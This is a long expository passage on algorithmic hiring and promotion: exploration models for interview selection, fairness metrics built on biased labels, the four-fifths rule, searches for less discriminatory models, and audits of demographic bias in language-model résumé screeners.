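The performance model is most valuable when earlier managers accepted everyone in the group, because the firm then knows how all of them performed and its predictions are as good as the files allow. Few firms can afford to hire everyone, but they can interview some people they are unsure about.

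### A model that seeks out unfamiliar applicants

Li, Raymond and Bergman examined what would happen if a firm did this, in a 2020 working paper that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2026. They used 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at the Fortune 500 firm. Its recruiters read résumés to decide whom to interview and rejected about 95% of applicants at that stage. About one interview in ten led to a hire.

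The researchers trained two models on applicants from 2016 and 2017 who had been interviewed, to predict whether an applicant would get and accept a job if interviewed. They decided against predicting the recruiters' choices or counting applicants who weren't interviewed as failures, because both approaches treat the recruiters' decisions as correct. They then used each model to select interviewees from the 39,947 people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019, selecting as many as the recruiters had.

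The standard model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploration model added a bonus for uncertainty. Economists compare this problem to a gambler facing a row of slot machines, who must divide the coins between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that are barely tested. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), an earlier draft of the study, gives the exploration model's score as

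$$s(X)=\hat{E}[\,Y\mid X\,]+\alpha\sqrt{(X-\bar{X})'\,V^{-1}\,(X-\bar{X})},\qquad V=\sum_{j}(X_j-\bar{X})(X_j-\bar{X})'$$

The first term is the predicted chance of being hired, as in the standard model. The square root is the exploration bonus. *X* is the applicant's list of features, *X̄* is the average list, and *V* adds up how much the people in the training data differ from that average. The bonus is therefore largest for applicants whose features are rare in the data. The researchers set *α* at 1.96, so the score is roughly the most optimistic estimate consistent with the data.

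Suppose the training data cover 1,000 people and contain one feature, a theatre degree, which 50 of them have. The formula adds 0.27 to a theatre graduate's score and 0.01 to everyone else's. A theatre graduate with a predicted chance of 0.15 would outrank an applicant without the degree whose predicted chance is 0.35. If the firm interviews 150 more theatre graduates, the amount added to their scores falls to 0.13, and their scores then depend more on how earlier theatre graduates did.

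The models chose very different people. The hiring rates for the models are estimates, while the recruiters' rate is the actual one.

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic | White | Asian | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (all applicants) | 13.3% | 28.5% | 58.2% | |
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 33.8% | 56.8% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 40.2% | 55.5% | 32% |
| Exploration model | 24.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% | 27% |
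| Exploration model without race, ethnicity or gender | 14.1% | 22.6% | 63.3% | Slightly under 27% |

Both models appear far more likely than the firm's recruiters to pick people the firm would hire. But the standard model more than halved the Black and Hispanic share of those selected, while the exploration model more than doubled it. Both raised the share of women, from 34% under the recruiters to 41% with the standard model and 38% with the exploration model. The racial contrast was similar when the researchers used job offers as the target, whether accepted or not. The Black and Hispanic share was then below 2% with the standard model and about 15% with the exploration model.

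The standard model did not reverse any bias in the recruiters' choices. Black and Hispanic people were 13% of applicants, about 9% of those interviewed and under 5% of those hired. Their chance of being hired after an interview was therefore roughly half the average, which probably explains why the standard model gave them lower scores. Interviewers may have treated these applicants unfairly, or the applicants may have turned down more offers or been weaker on average.

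Rambachan and Roth's argument requires recruiters to have information that the model lacks, and these recruiters had very little beyond the application. A reversal seems more plausible at a later stage, when managers have met the candidates.

### Estimating outcomes that nobody recorded

The models often chose people the recruiters had rejected, so nobody knows whether the firm would have hired them. Li and colleagues addressed this problem in three ways, each with different assumptions.

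The researchers began with the 2,275 people who were interviewed in 2018–19 and whose outcomes are known. To compare the models with the recruiters, they needed to know how strongly the recruiters had favoured each person. The firm did not record this, so they trained another model to mimic the recruiters' decisions. Given one applicant who had been interviewed and one who had not, this model ranked the interviewed applicant higher 77% of the time.

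The researchers then compared the half of the interviewees that each model ranked highest. The firm hired 7% of the people who were in the mimicking model's top half but not the standard model's, and 17% of those who were in the standard model's top half but not the mimicking model's. The exploration model did about as well as the standard one. Copying the recruiters was therefore a poor way to find people this firm would hire. But the comparison may be unfair to the recruiters, who could have contributed mainly by rejecting hopeless applicants before the interview.

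To include the rejected applicants, the researchers reweighted the results of those who had interviews. If recruiters interviewed one in twenty applicants with a certain kind of file, each interviewed person with that file stands in for twenty. With *p(X)* as the chance that recruiters would interview someone with features *X*, the estimated hiring rate for a model's choices is

$$E\!\left[\frac{M(X)}{p(X)}\,Y\;\middle|\;\text{interviewed}\right]$$

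where *M(X)* is 1 if the model would choose the person and 0 if not. This formula works because each model chose the same number of people as the recruiters. It produced the estimates of 32% and 27%.

Reweighting assumes that, among people with the same recorded features, recruiters did not pick out those with better prospects. This assumption is reasonable here because recruiters never met applicants and the firm's software reduced each application to a standard set of fields. But recruiters saw some details the models lacked, such as the name of a university instead of just its rank.

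The firm assigned applications to screeners at random, and some screeners were much more lenient than others, which allowed a check of the assumption behind the reweighting. If screeners were good at spotting hidden strengths, the few people whom strict screeners let through should have done better at interview than the many whom lenient screeners let through. They did not, which supports the assumption.

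The researchers also used the random assignment to study marginal applicants, who got an interview only because a lenient screener read their file. The firm hired 8.5% of the marginal applicants with high exploration scores and 6.3% of those with low ones. For the standard model, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. Both differences favour the models, but they are small enough to be due to chance.

Among the standard model's marginal applicants, 4.5% of high scorers were Black or Hispanic, compared with 13.9% of low scorers, which is a clear difference. For the exploration model, the share was higher among high scorers (9.8%) than low scorers (6.9%), but that difference could also be chance. The evidence that a standard model would reduce the Black and Hispanic share at this firm is therefore stronger than the evidence that the exploration model's extra choices would perform as well as estimated.

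The small number of hires is another reason for caution. The firm hired only about 470 people from 88,666 applications, and fewer than 25 of those hired were Black or Hispanic. Any estimate of how a much larger group of Black and Hispanic interviewees would have done depends heavily on those few people.

### Removing race and gender, or setting a quota

Both models had access to each applicant's race, ethnicity and gender, which an employer may be unable or unwilling to use. When the researchers removed this information from the exploration model, the Black and Hispanic share fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' 9%. The estimated hiring rate fell only slightly.

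The Asian share changed the most, rising from 43% to 63%. More than half of all applicants were Asian, so a model that used race treated Asian applicants as more familiar and gave them a smaller bonus. Without race, the model gave them a larger bonus because their education and work histories were less common. The blinded model also gave Asian applicants more credit for attending a highly ranked university. Removing a protected trait can therefore change who benefits from exploration in ways a developer might not foresee.

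Li and colleagues also tried adding a quota to the standard model, so that the Black and Hispanic share of interviews roughly matched the share of applicants. The estimated hiring rate fell to about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. They attribute the drop to timing, because applications arrived continuously and the quota required about one Black or Hispanic interviewee from every 100 applicants, however strong that batch was.

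Timing probably doesn't fully explain the result. Black and Hispanic people were less than a fifth of those chosen under the quota. Even if the firm had hired none of them, the overall hiring rate would have been about 26% if everyone else had been hired at the same rate as the people the standard model usually chose. The result is a reason to be cautious about this rigid quota, but it is weak evidence about quotas in general.

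The exploration bonus does not guarantee any group a share of interviews. In the real data, the Black and Hispanic share of the exploration model's choices showed no clear decline over the 16 months, but neither model visibly learned anything during that period. The researchers therefore ran simulations in which one group's chance of success changed during 2018. When Black applicants became much more likely to succeed, the exploration model learned this sooner than the standard model, which rarely selected Black applicants. When a minority group became less likely to succeed, the exploration model selected far fewer of its members.

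### When the outcome is another decision

The main limit of *Hiring as Exploration* is that it measures quality by whether an applicant was hired, which depends on a vote by the firm's interviewers. If the interviewers undervalued some group, both models would learn to do the same, and the high estimated hiring rates would partly measure agreement with the interviewers. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the study as a test of whether models can improve the firm's decisions by the firm's own standards.

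Performance ratings were available for only 180 of the people hired, and promotion records for 233. People whom the mimicking model scored highly were less likely to receive a top rating. People whom the standard and exploration models scored highly were more likely to receive a top rating and to be promoted, but only the link between exploration scores and promotion was statistically clear. These figures give no sign that recruiters were giving up easy hires to find better employees. They also cannot establish that the models would find better employees, because the sample is small, it leaves out everyone the firm did not hire, and ratings and promotions are themselves human judgements.

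The models made hypothetical choices years after the firm had decided whom to interview, so the exploration model could learn only from the applicants recruiters had interviewed. If it chose 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it could update its predictions with only those five results. Li and colleagues say an ideal study would randomly assign the choice of interviewees to recruiters, a standard model or an exploration model, and interview everyone chosen.

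They suggest that the same approach could apply to promotion, but a trial would require more of the company than an interview does. To learn how someone like Dana Ruiz would manage, the freight company would have to put her in charge of a team, perhaps while its usual manager was on leave. The company would then have a label for her that did not depend on whether earlier panels had liked her file, provided that whoever judged her performance did so fairly.

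## How evaluation criteria decide which model is used

Few companies would run a trial like that. They usually judge a new model by how well it predicts the labels in old files. Developers often build several models and keep the one that scores best, so the choice of test can affect who gets promoted. When the labels are past decisions, the model that scores best is the one that agrees most with the people who made them. The Army's developers, for instance, reported how often AutoCSL's scores were close to human reviewers' scores.

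### Two models scored on the same records

The invented company with line and support jobs promoted 320 of its 2,000 employees. All 320 were ready, but most came from line jobs. Suppose the developers propose two models for filling the next 320 places. The copying model ranks all ready line staff above all ready support staff, while the readiness model ranks people by readiness alone. Both models break ties at random, and the developers test both on the old records.

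The copying model selects 320 of the 400 ready line staff. The managers promoted 60% of that group, so about 192 of the selections match a past promotion. The other 128 don't, and the model misses 128 people the managers promoted, for a total of 256 errors in 2,000 records and an accuracy of 87.2%. The readiness model selects 320 of all 800 ready employees, of whom the managers promoted 40%. It matches about 128 past promotions and makes 384 errors, so its accuracy is 80.8%.

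Both models select only employees who are ready for promotion. The readiness model selects 160 men and 160 women, while the copying model selects 224 men and 96 women. A company that approves the more accurate model will choose the copying model, which scores 6.4 percentage points higher. The readiness model would score lower than a program that promoted nobody, which would be 84% accurate because it would match the managers' decisions on the 1,680 employees they did not promote.

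### Fairness measures that rely on labels

A company can add a fairness check to its accuracy test, but many of these checks use the same labels. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, describes several common ones. Equal opportunity requires a model to select the same share of the qualified people in each group. Predictive parity requires that the people selected turn out to be qualified equally often in each group. When developers calculate these measures, "qualified" means having the label 1. With *Ŷ* for the model's decision, *Y* for the label, *m* for men and *w* for women, the two conditions are

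$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,\,m)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,\,w)\qquad\text{(equal opportunity)}$$

$$P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=1,\,m)=P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=1,\,w)\qquad\text{(predictive parity)}$$

The table applies both to the two models, and to a third that repeats every past decision exactly.

| | Copying model | Readiness model | Exact repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against past decisions | 87.2% | 80.8% | 100% |
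| Past promotees selected again: men / women | 70% / 45% | 40% / 40% | 100% / 100% |
| Selected people with a past promotion: men / women | 60% / 60% | 48% / 32% | 100% / 100% |
| Selection ratio for women | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Ready people selected: men / women | 56% / 24% | 40% / 40% | 48% / 32% |

Measuring equal opportunity helps reveal a problem with the copying model, which selects 70% of the men whom the managers promoted but only 45% of the women they promoted. Many of those women worked in support, where the model selects nobody. But the exact repeat of the managers' decisions gets a perfect score on equal opportunity, although it selects women at two-thirds of the men's rate.

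Predictive parity ranks the two proposed models in the wrong order. The copying model passes, and the readiness model fails because fewer of the women it selects had been promoted before. An auditor who trusted the labels would conclude that the readiness model was too generous to women. The last row of the table shows that this conclusion is wrong, but a real company could not calculate that row.

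Researchers can measure how misleading such checks are by introducing the label errors themselves. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) did this with software that outlines objects in pictures. On one set of face images, as the researchers distorted more of the labels, the performance gap between groups seemed to shrink from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the distorted labels, but grew from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against the correct ones. Employers have no set of correct labels with which to detect a similar mistake, though choosing managers is very different from outlining faces.

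### A search through thousands of promotion models

Jaramillo, Squires and Togelius (2024) examined the same conflict in *Understanding trade-offs in classifier bias with quality-diversity optimization*, using a public dataset that records which of 54,808 employees were promoted. To create a known bias, they drew a sample of 4,384 people, half of them women, in which 65% of the men and 35% of the women had been promoted.

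They then generated many small neural networks by repeatedly changing the numbers inside them. They sorted the networks onto a grid by two ratios: women's promotion rate relative to men's, and younger employees' rate relative to older employees'. They kept only the most accurate network in each square. A developer can use the grid to see how much accuracy they would lose by choosing a model with more even promotion rates.

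The most accurate network agreed with 68.8% of the labels and promoted women at 24% of the men's rate. The best network with both ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 agreed with 64.8% of the labels and promoted women at 83% of the men's rate. A company that chose a model by accuracy alone would gain four percentage points of agreement with the labels, but the gap between men's and women's promotion rates would be much larger.

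Women in the sample were promoted at 54% of the rate for men, so the most accurate network widened the gap in its training data, as the copying model did.

The four points are also a loss only when accuracy is measured against the skewed labels. Predicting promotion for every man and no woman would be 65% accurate on this sample. When Jaramillo and colleagues drew a sample with equal promotion rates for all groups, staying within the range lowered accuracy by about one point instead of four. Most of the apparent loss thus seems to come from the bias they had added. They scored the networks on the whole sample, without holding any files back, so the exact figures may not carry over to new employees.

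In another of their samples, promotion rates were equal for men and women overall, and for younger and older employees overall, but about twice as high for some combinations of sex and age as for others. A model that copied this pattern exactly would have had a perfect ratio on both traits, so the fairness check would not have detected the disparity.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

The grid is an example of multiplicity within one target: its networks all predict the same labels but select different people. Training involves random choices, such as the order in which the program reads the records, so running it twice can produce two different models. Computer scientists call the set of near-equal models the Rashomon set, after a film in which four people give conflicting accounts of a murder. If *h*<sub>0</sub> is the best model found, *L* is its error on the data *D* and *ε*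 is the extra error a company will tolerate, the set is

$$\mathcal R_\varepsilon=\{\,h:\;L(h;D)\le L(h_0;D)+\varepsilon\,\}$$

When one model has a smaller gap between groups than another and about the same accuracy, researchers call it a less discriminatory algorithm. US discrimination law gives employers a reason to look for one.

The company with line and support jobs could first change how it breaks ties. All 400 ready line staff have the same score, so selecting all 120 women and 200 of the 280 men would raise the selection ratio from 0.43 to 0.60 and leave the expected accuracy at 87.2%. The company could then replace men in line jobs with ready women from support, and each swap would lower the expected number of matches by 0.4. After 40 swaps, it would select 160 men and 160 women, with an expected accuracy of 85.6%.

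The company would lose 1.6 points of accuracy and have equal numbers. But it would promote every ready woman in a line job, 40 of the 280 ready women in support, and none of the 120 ready men in support. The search would have corrected the total for women but left most of the managers' preference for line jobs in place.

*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) works out how far this kind of search could go. The method starts from the best possible yes-or-no prediction for each person and reverses the predictions where doing so reduces accuracy least. If someone has a probability *p* of a positive outcome, reversing the best prediction lowers the expected number of correct predictions by |2*p* − 1|, which is 0.04 when *p* is 52%. Eliminating the gap in selection rates lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on two of three standard datasets, one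 on credit and one on health, and by slightly more than two points on the third, on incomes.

Models picked at random from those with nearly equal performance were much less even across groups than the fairest one, so a company is unlikely to find the fairest model by chance. Dai and colleagues also changed predictions one person at a time, using each person's group membership. Ordinary training may be unable to produce some of the resulting models, so the reported figures are best read as an upper limit.

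Ordinary retraining can still help. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Hays, Laufer and colleagues trained about four million models on public data about incomes, employment and mortgages. The gap in selection rates between white people and others frequently varied by about 20%, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5%.

Sceptics object that such a search could go on forever, since the next model might always be better. Hays and colleagues answer with a stopping rule. Let *U<sub>t</sub>* be the gap of the best model after *t* attempts, *c* the cost of training another model and *b* the value of reducing the gap by one unit. The company can stop when

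$$b\cdot E[\,U_t-U_{t+1}\,]\le c$$

The exact expected gain is unknown, so the method calculates an upper limit on it from the models trained so far. In the experiments, after about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent. The datasets were small, however, and the researchers expect models trained on larger ones to vary less. They leave the problem of selective labels for later work.

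A smaller gap in the test data may also disappear among new applicants. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) give the extreme example of a rule that memorises the right answer for everyone in one dataset and selects everyone in another. It has perfect accuracy on the first and no gap on the second, but it is useless. They conclude that numbers alone are not enough to establish that one model is a real alternative to another. Finding the best alternative is computationally intractable in general, but in some of their tests, randomly generated models narrowed the gap on new data without performing worse.

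Rejected applicants rarely have the data or computing power for such a search. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes training as few as seven small models and extrapolating from them to estimate how evenly a large model could treat different groups at a given level of error. The paper tests this method only on synthetic data, and an employer would still have to supply a small sample of its training data.

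In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic objection that equally good models tend to miss the same people. They used the public hospital data behind the study of medical costs, and counted patients as qualified if they would have at least a certain number of chronic illnesses. They used four methods to generate nearly equally good models, and had each model select the patients it scored highest. Depending on the method, 10% to 30% of qualified patients were not selected by any model.

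Many fairer selections were possible with just as many qualified patients. In the fairest selection any model produced, the Black patients still had about 1.2 times as many chronic illnesses as the white patients, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get in. The researchers could construct an equally good selection with a ratio of about 0.9, but only by using information about which patients were qualified, which a hospital would not have in advance. Their result therefore measures what the models miss and gives a reason to collect better information, but it does not provide a method for selecting patients.

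All these searches also use the labels to judge whether models are equally good. If the labels are past promotions, the searches would exclude the readiness model at the start, because it scores 6.4 points lower.

### Limits of the four-fifths threshold

Comparing selection rates avoids this problem because it needs no labels. Raghavan and Kim count this as a strength in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, since biased records cannot distort the result. In the table above, the selection ratio flags both the copying model and the exact repeat, which passes the other fairness checks.

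Raghavan and Kim nevertheless think that developers rely too heavily on the four-fifths threshold. It began as a rule of thumb to help US agencies decide which cases to examine, and a model can pass it without being any good, since one that selected people at random would pass.

The result also depends on how selective the employer is. If a company hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, the difference is only half a percentage point, but the ratio is 0.75 and the company falls below the threshold. If it hires 90% and 73%, the difference is 17 percentage points, but the ratio is 0.81 and it passes. Small numbers also make the ratio unstable, as the freight company's shortlist showed. Statistical significance tests help with small samples, but in very large ones they can flag differences too small to matter.

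A company can also pick a cut-off at which the groups pass at similar rates even if one group ranks much lower overall. If a manager then reads the candidates in order of score, the lower-ranked group is still at a disadvantage.

Developers who check a model before anyone uses it must guess who will apply, because the same model might pass with applicants in New York and fail with applicants in Atlanta. A firm could improve the model's test result without changing the model by adding well-qualified members of one group to the test data.

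In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) show how much an evaluation's result depends on which applicants are counted together. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications screened by pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. It also tried to remove bias from each model before use.

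Across all the jobs, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But when the researchers examined each job separately, 10.6% of the jobs with enough data had a ratio below four-fifths for Black applicants and a statistically significant difference. These jobs received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The true number of such jobs may be higher, because most applicants did not state their race and the researchers left out jobs with too few who did.

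Selection rates also cannot show whether several employers turn away the same people, because all of them could pass the four-fifths test while doing so. Among people who applied for ten jobs through pymetrics, 4% were not recommended for any of them, which is more than chance would produce.

Raghavan and Kim would still compare selection rates, but before a model is used they would also check how well it predicts, whether it predicts equally well for each group, and whether people with the same score have the same outcomes regardless of group. They acknowledge that these three checks all depend on the labels. To look for label bias, they suggest fitting a separate model for each group and comparing the models. This could reveal that managers judged men and women with similar files differently. It would not detect label bias in the company with line and support jobs, where the best model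 is the same for men and women.

### When a fairness constraint improves accuracy

Developers can build fairness into training as a constraint, such as equal selection rates for men and women, instead of testing for it afterwards. Cofone disputes the common assumption that this must make a model less accurate, arguing that "accurate" only means close to the chosen label. If the label is biased, a constraint may bring the model closer to the quality the company cares about.

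Suppose a company has 100 men and 100 women with equally good files, and these promotion records:

| File | People of each sex | Men promoted | Women promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 90% | 45% |
| Fair | 30 | 60% | 30% |
| Weak | 50 | 20% | 10% |

The company has 40 places, and its model can infer sex from proxies. The model ranks men with strong files first, men with fair files second and women with strong files third, so it selects 20 men with strong files, 20 men with fair files and no women. If it must select men and women at equal rates, it selects the 20 men and 20 women with strong files.

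| Expected number among the 40 selected | No constraint | Equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Past promotions matched | 30 | 27 |
| Ready, if managers overlooked half of the ready women | 30 | 36 |
| Ready, if the labels are correct for everyone | 30 | 27 |

If the managers had overlooked half of the ready women, the constraint would bring in six more ready people. If the women really were less often ready, perhaps because fewer had a qualification that the files leave out, it would bring in three fewer. The records are identical in both cases, so the usual test would show a loss of three matches either way. Cofone is right that the trade-off is not universal, but a company cannot use the argument to work out which case it is in.

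The type of constraint also matters. Assume that the managers overlooked ready women at random, so that the women they promoted are a fair sample of those who were ready. With *R* = 1 for someone who is ready,

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,\,w)=P(\hat Y=1\mid R=1,\,w)$$

The left side uses only the flawed labels, but it equals the quantity the company would like to know. Equal opportunity can therefore work even though half of the ready women have the wrong label. In the example, selecting the strong men and strong women recovers 39% of past promotees and 39% of ready people within each sex. The same label errors distort predictive parity, because women with strong files appear half as successful as men with strong files. To satisfy it, the company would have to turn these women away or add weaker men until the two groups appeared equally successful.

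*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) argues that constraints on a model's predictions cannot deal with errors in its training labels. That isn't always true, because a constraint can sometimes undo their effect on who is selected. But this requires the errors to be random within the group, which the company can't check from the labels alone. In the company with line and support jobs, the errors weren't random, since the managers mostly overlooked ready women because of where they worked. The equation therefore fails, and the exact repeat passes.

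A constraint can also correct too much. In one of the image experiments, the measured gap between groups was 8.3 points when the true gap was 1.7. Closing the measured gap could have reversed the true gap and made it larger. With a different kind of labeling error, the measured gap was smaller than the true one.

When labels are biased, developers might even do better to leave some of them out. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), researchers changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative. This harmed fairness considerably more than having few records from that group. When even a fifth of those labels were changed, omitting the group from the training data was better than including it. In the example with strong, fair and weak files, a model trained only on the men's records would score strong files from men and women equally and select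 the 20 strong men and 20 strong women. This works only if equally strong files indicate equally good candidates in both groups.

### Tests that do not rely on past decisions

To find out which case it is in, a company needs evidence that doesn't come from its own earlier decisions. The most direct evidence is later performance. The company can compare how men and women who had the same score at promotion performed afterward, much as the retail study compared potential ratings with performance a year later. If the women did better, the model has probably been scoring women too low.

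Comparing the success rates of promoted women and men takes a lot of promotions. Suppose 80% of the women and 65% of the men succeed. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, a company would need about 140 people in each group. The freight company, which promotes five people at a time, would need more than fifty rounds. The comparison also leaves out everyone the model rejected, and it is only as reliable as the measure of performance.

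A company can learn about candidates it would otherwise reject by advancing some of them at random. Jain and colleagues tested a cautious version of this on the hospital data. They gave three-quarters of the places to the highest scorers and filled the rest by lottery from the next-highest, with two people in the lottery for each remaining place. The share of selected patients who were qualified fell by less than one percentage point in most of the comparisons they report, and by about two points at most.

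For the freight company's shortlist of 20, this would mean taking the top 15 and drawing five of the next ten. Dana Ruiz, in 31st place, would still miss out. A lottery near the cut-off carries little risk because it includes only people the model rates highly, but that also means the company learns little about people the model badly underrates. In the company with line and support jobs, the lottery would never include anyone in support, so that company would have to reserve some random places for support staff. It could then estimate how well other models would have chosen, because it would know each person's chance of being drawn and wouldn't have to guess how recruiters had picked people.

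Blind re-rating is quicker, since it uses old files. Experienced managers would rate a random sample of them against written criteria for the next job, without seeing names, sex or whether the company had promoted the person. At least two managers should rate each file, so the company can see how much they disagree. If passed-over women receive high ratings more often than passed-over men, the company's labels are probably biased. The Army's mock board used old records in a similar way, rating the same files with and without photographs.

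The re-rated files could also help find mistakes in the rest of the data. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* describes a way to trace a model's wrong predictions back to the training records that most affected them. The method needs trustworthy test labels, and carefully re-rated files are better candidates than the original decisions. The company could then review the suspect records by hand.

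Re-rating cannot remove bias that is already in the files, such as an unfair appraisal or a project that went to someone else. Raters may also share the old managers' preferences. If they believe that only line staff can lead, hiding a candidate's sex will make little difference. The company should therefore hide the job type from some raters and compare the results. It could do the same with the part-time months in Ruiz's file from 2022.

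## Language models as screeners, and preferences set by their developers

An employer can also use a general-purpose language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, instead of training a model on its own records. The freight company could paste in Dana Ruiz's file and a description of the manager's job, and ask for a score out of 100. It would need no labels. What counts as a good candidate would depend on how another company built the model, rather than on the freight company's old promotion decisions. Its managers' opinions would still reach the model through Ruiz's appraisals.

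That work starts with pretraining. A developer collects an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and trains the model to predict each word from the words before it:

$$\min_\theta\; -\sum_t \log p_\theta\big(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}\big)$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and *w<sub>t</sub>* is the word at position *t*. The label is the word the writer used next. If the text mostly calls nurses "she" and surgeons "he", a model that predicts such text well will learn the association and may apply it to applicants.

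Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. Developers fix this through post-training. In one of its steps, supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on sample requests paired with good answers. Few of the samples may concern hiring, but answers about fairness, or about what makes a résumé strong, could still affect how the model rates applicants.

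In preference training, people or another AI model compare two answers to the same request, often following rules that the developer has written. A standard formula turns these choices into a score *r* for each answer:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

The developer then adjusts the model to produce answers that score highly. If raters mark down answers that seem prejudiced against women, the model could learn to rate women and men equally, or to rate women higher, even if no rater ever saw a résumé. Many developers also reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. This training has no obvious link to hiring, but it may change how the model handles any request.

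### One test for fourteen models

A paired-résumé test compares the results of applications that are identical except for a cue to the applicant's group. In June 2026, Gao, Jiang and Yan reported such a test of fourteen language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They used 6,006 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs, matched to the large employers in a field experiment by the economists Kline, Rose and Walters. For each advertisement they made four pairs of applicant profiles, 24,024 pairs in all. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They gave each model one profile at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

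GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for white names. Kline and colleagues found a gap of 1.6 points within employers when they sent fictitious applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms. Nine of the thirteen later models favoured Black names, by between 0.37 points (Gemini-2.5-flash) and 3.01 points (Llama-3.1-8B), and the other four showed no clear gap. The two smallest of the nine gaps could be due to chance, given the number of tests.

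The results for gender, from 48,048 pairs and thirteen of the models, were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other twelve favoured women, by 0.18 points (Gemma-4-31B) to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku). Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap.

These averages understate how many decisions changed with the name. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two profiles in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. About 2,180 of those decisions favoured the Black name and 1,460 favoured the white name. A model with no average gap can therefore still accept one applicant and reject another who differs only in name.

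Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models past neutrality and later brought them closer to it. Their audit cannot test this because only one model represents 2023, and later models also differ from it in size and pretraining text. Release date alone doesn't explain the results either, since Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model that Meta released four months after Llama-3.1-8B, showed no clear racial gap. The audit shows that the direction of the gap differs between models, but not which training step produced the difference.

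### Experiments that vary the training step

A better test compares the base version of a model with the finished version, as Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) did for ten matched pairs in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. They generated résumés for 177 US occupations, added a section stating each candidate's sex, race and disability status, and had the models choose between two candidates.

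Post-training made the advantages for women and for Black candidates each about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates two and a half times as large. The final effects are still modest. Across the study's twenty finished models, a woman would beat an otherwise identical man about 53 times in 100. A Black candidate would beat an otherwise identical white one about 52 times in 100, and a disabled candidate would beat a non-disabled one about 48 times.

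The fivefold increase is less alarming than it sounds, because the base models' choices had almost nothing to do with qualifications either. Post-training made the weights on qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as large, so much of the growth in the effects of sex and race probably comes from models that had chosen nearly at random becoming able to do the task. The disability penalty grew less than the weight on any qualification.

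*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) made the same comparison with ten models and 76 occupations, but signalled race and sex through names, and age through graduation year. Post-training reduced the selection rate of applicants over 45, relative to those under 35, by 3.6 percentage points. The relative rate fell in eight of the ten models, most of all in IBM's Granite 4, which went from no age gap to a 10-point penalty for older applicants.

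Shifts towards Black and female applicants were only 1.1 to 1.5 points, and the racial shift disappeared when the researchers left out two models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4. The base versions of these models had put Black applicants at a disadvantage of about 7 points, which post-training nearly eliminated. Wang and colleagues may have found larger effects because they stated race and sex outright, which is a stronger cue than a name, but the two studies also used different models.

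Post-training also made the models agree with one another more. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models would choose that person less than half the time. The share of excluded applicants rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% with the post-trained models. Most of the increase seems to come from better agreement about qualifications, but the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of the older group and 14.5% of the younger.

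Post-training has several steps, and few developers release a copy of the model after each one. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its Olmo models, and Bone and colleagues used these copies to trace the age penalty to supervised fine-tuning. That step also improved the model's ability to choose by qualifications more than any other step did, so removing it would be a poor remedy.

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed a smaller Olmo model through every training step, but had it write stories about workers instead of making hiring decisions. When the prompt did not give the worker's sex, the model's odds of writing about a woman after supervised fine-tuning were 2.31 times the base model's. They rose to 2.77 times the base model's after preference training and 3.14 times after training on checkable answers.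 The base model needed a differently worded prompt, which may account for part of the first increase but not the later ones.

The model's behavior evidently cannot be explained by how often each sex appeared in the fine-tuning text alone. The text contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and it mentioned most of the occupations studied mainly in connection with men.

Wang and colleagues found a possible explanation for the disability penalty in the same kind of data. Among 110,295 safety-related examples used to fine-tune Olmo, 4.6% mentioned disability, 5.8% gender and 5.1% race. Examples that argued for a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. But nobody retrained the model with more such examples to see whether the penalty shrank. Overall, there is good evidence that post-training changes hiring preferences and some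 evidence that supervised fine-tuning causes the age penalty, but none of these experiments isolates the effect of preference training on a hiring decision.

### Résumés without names

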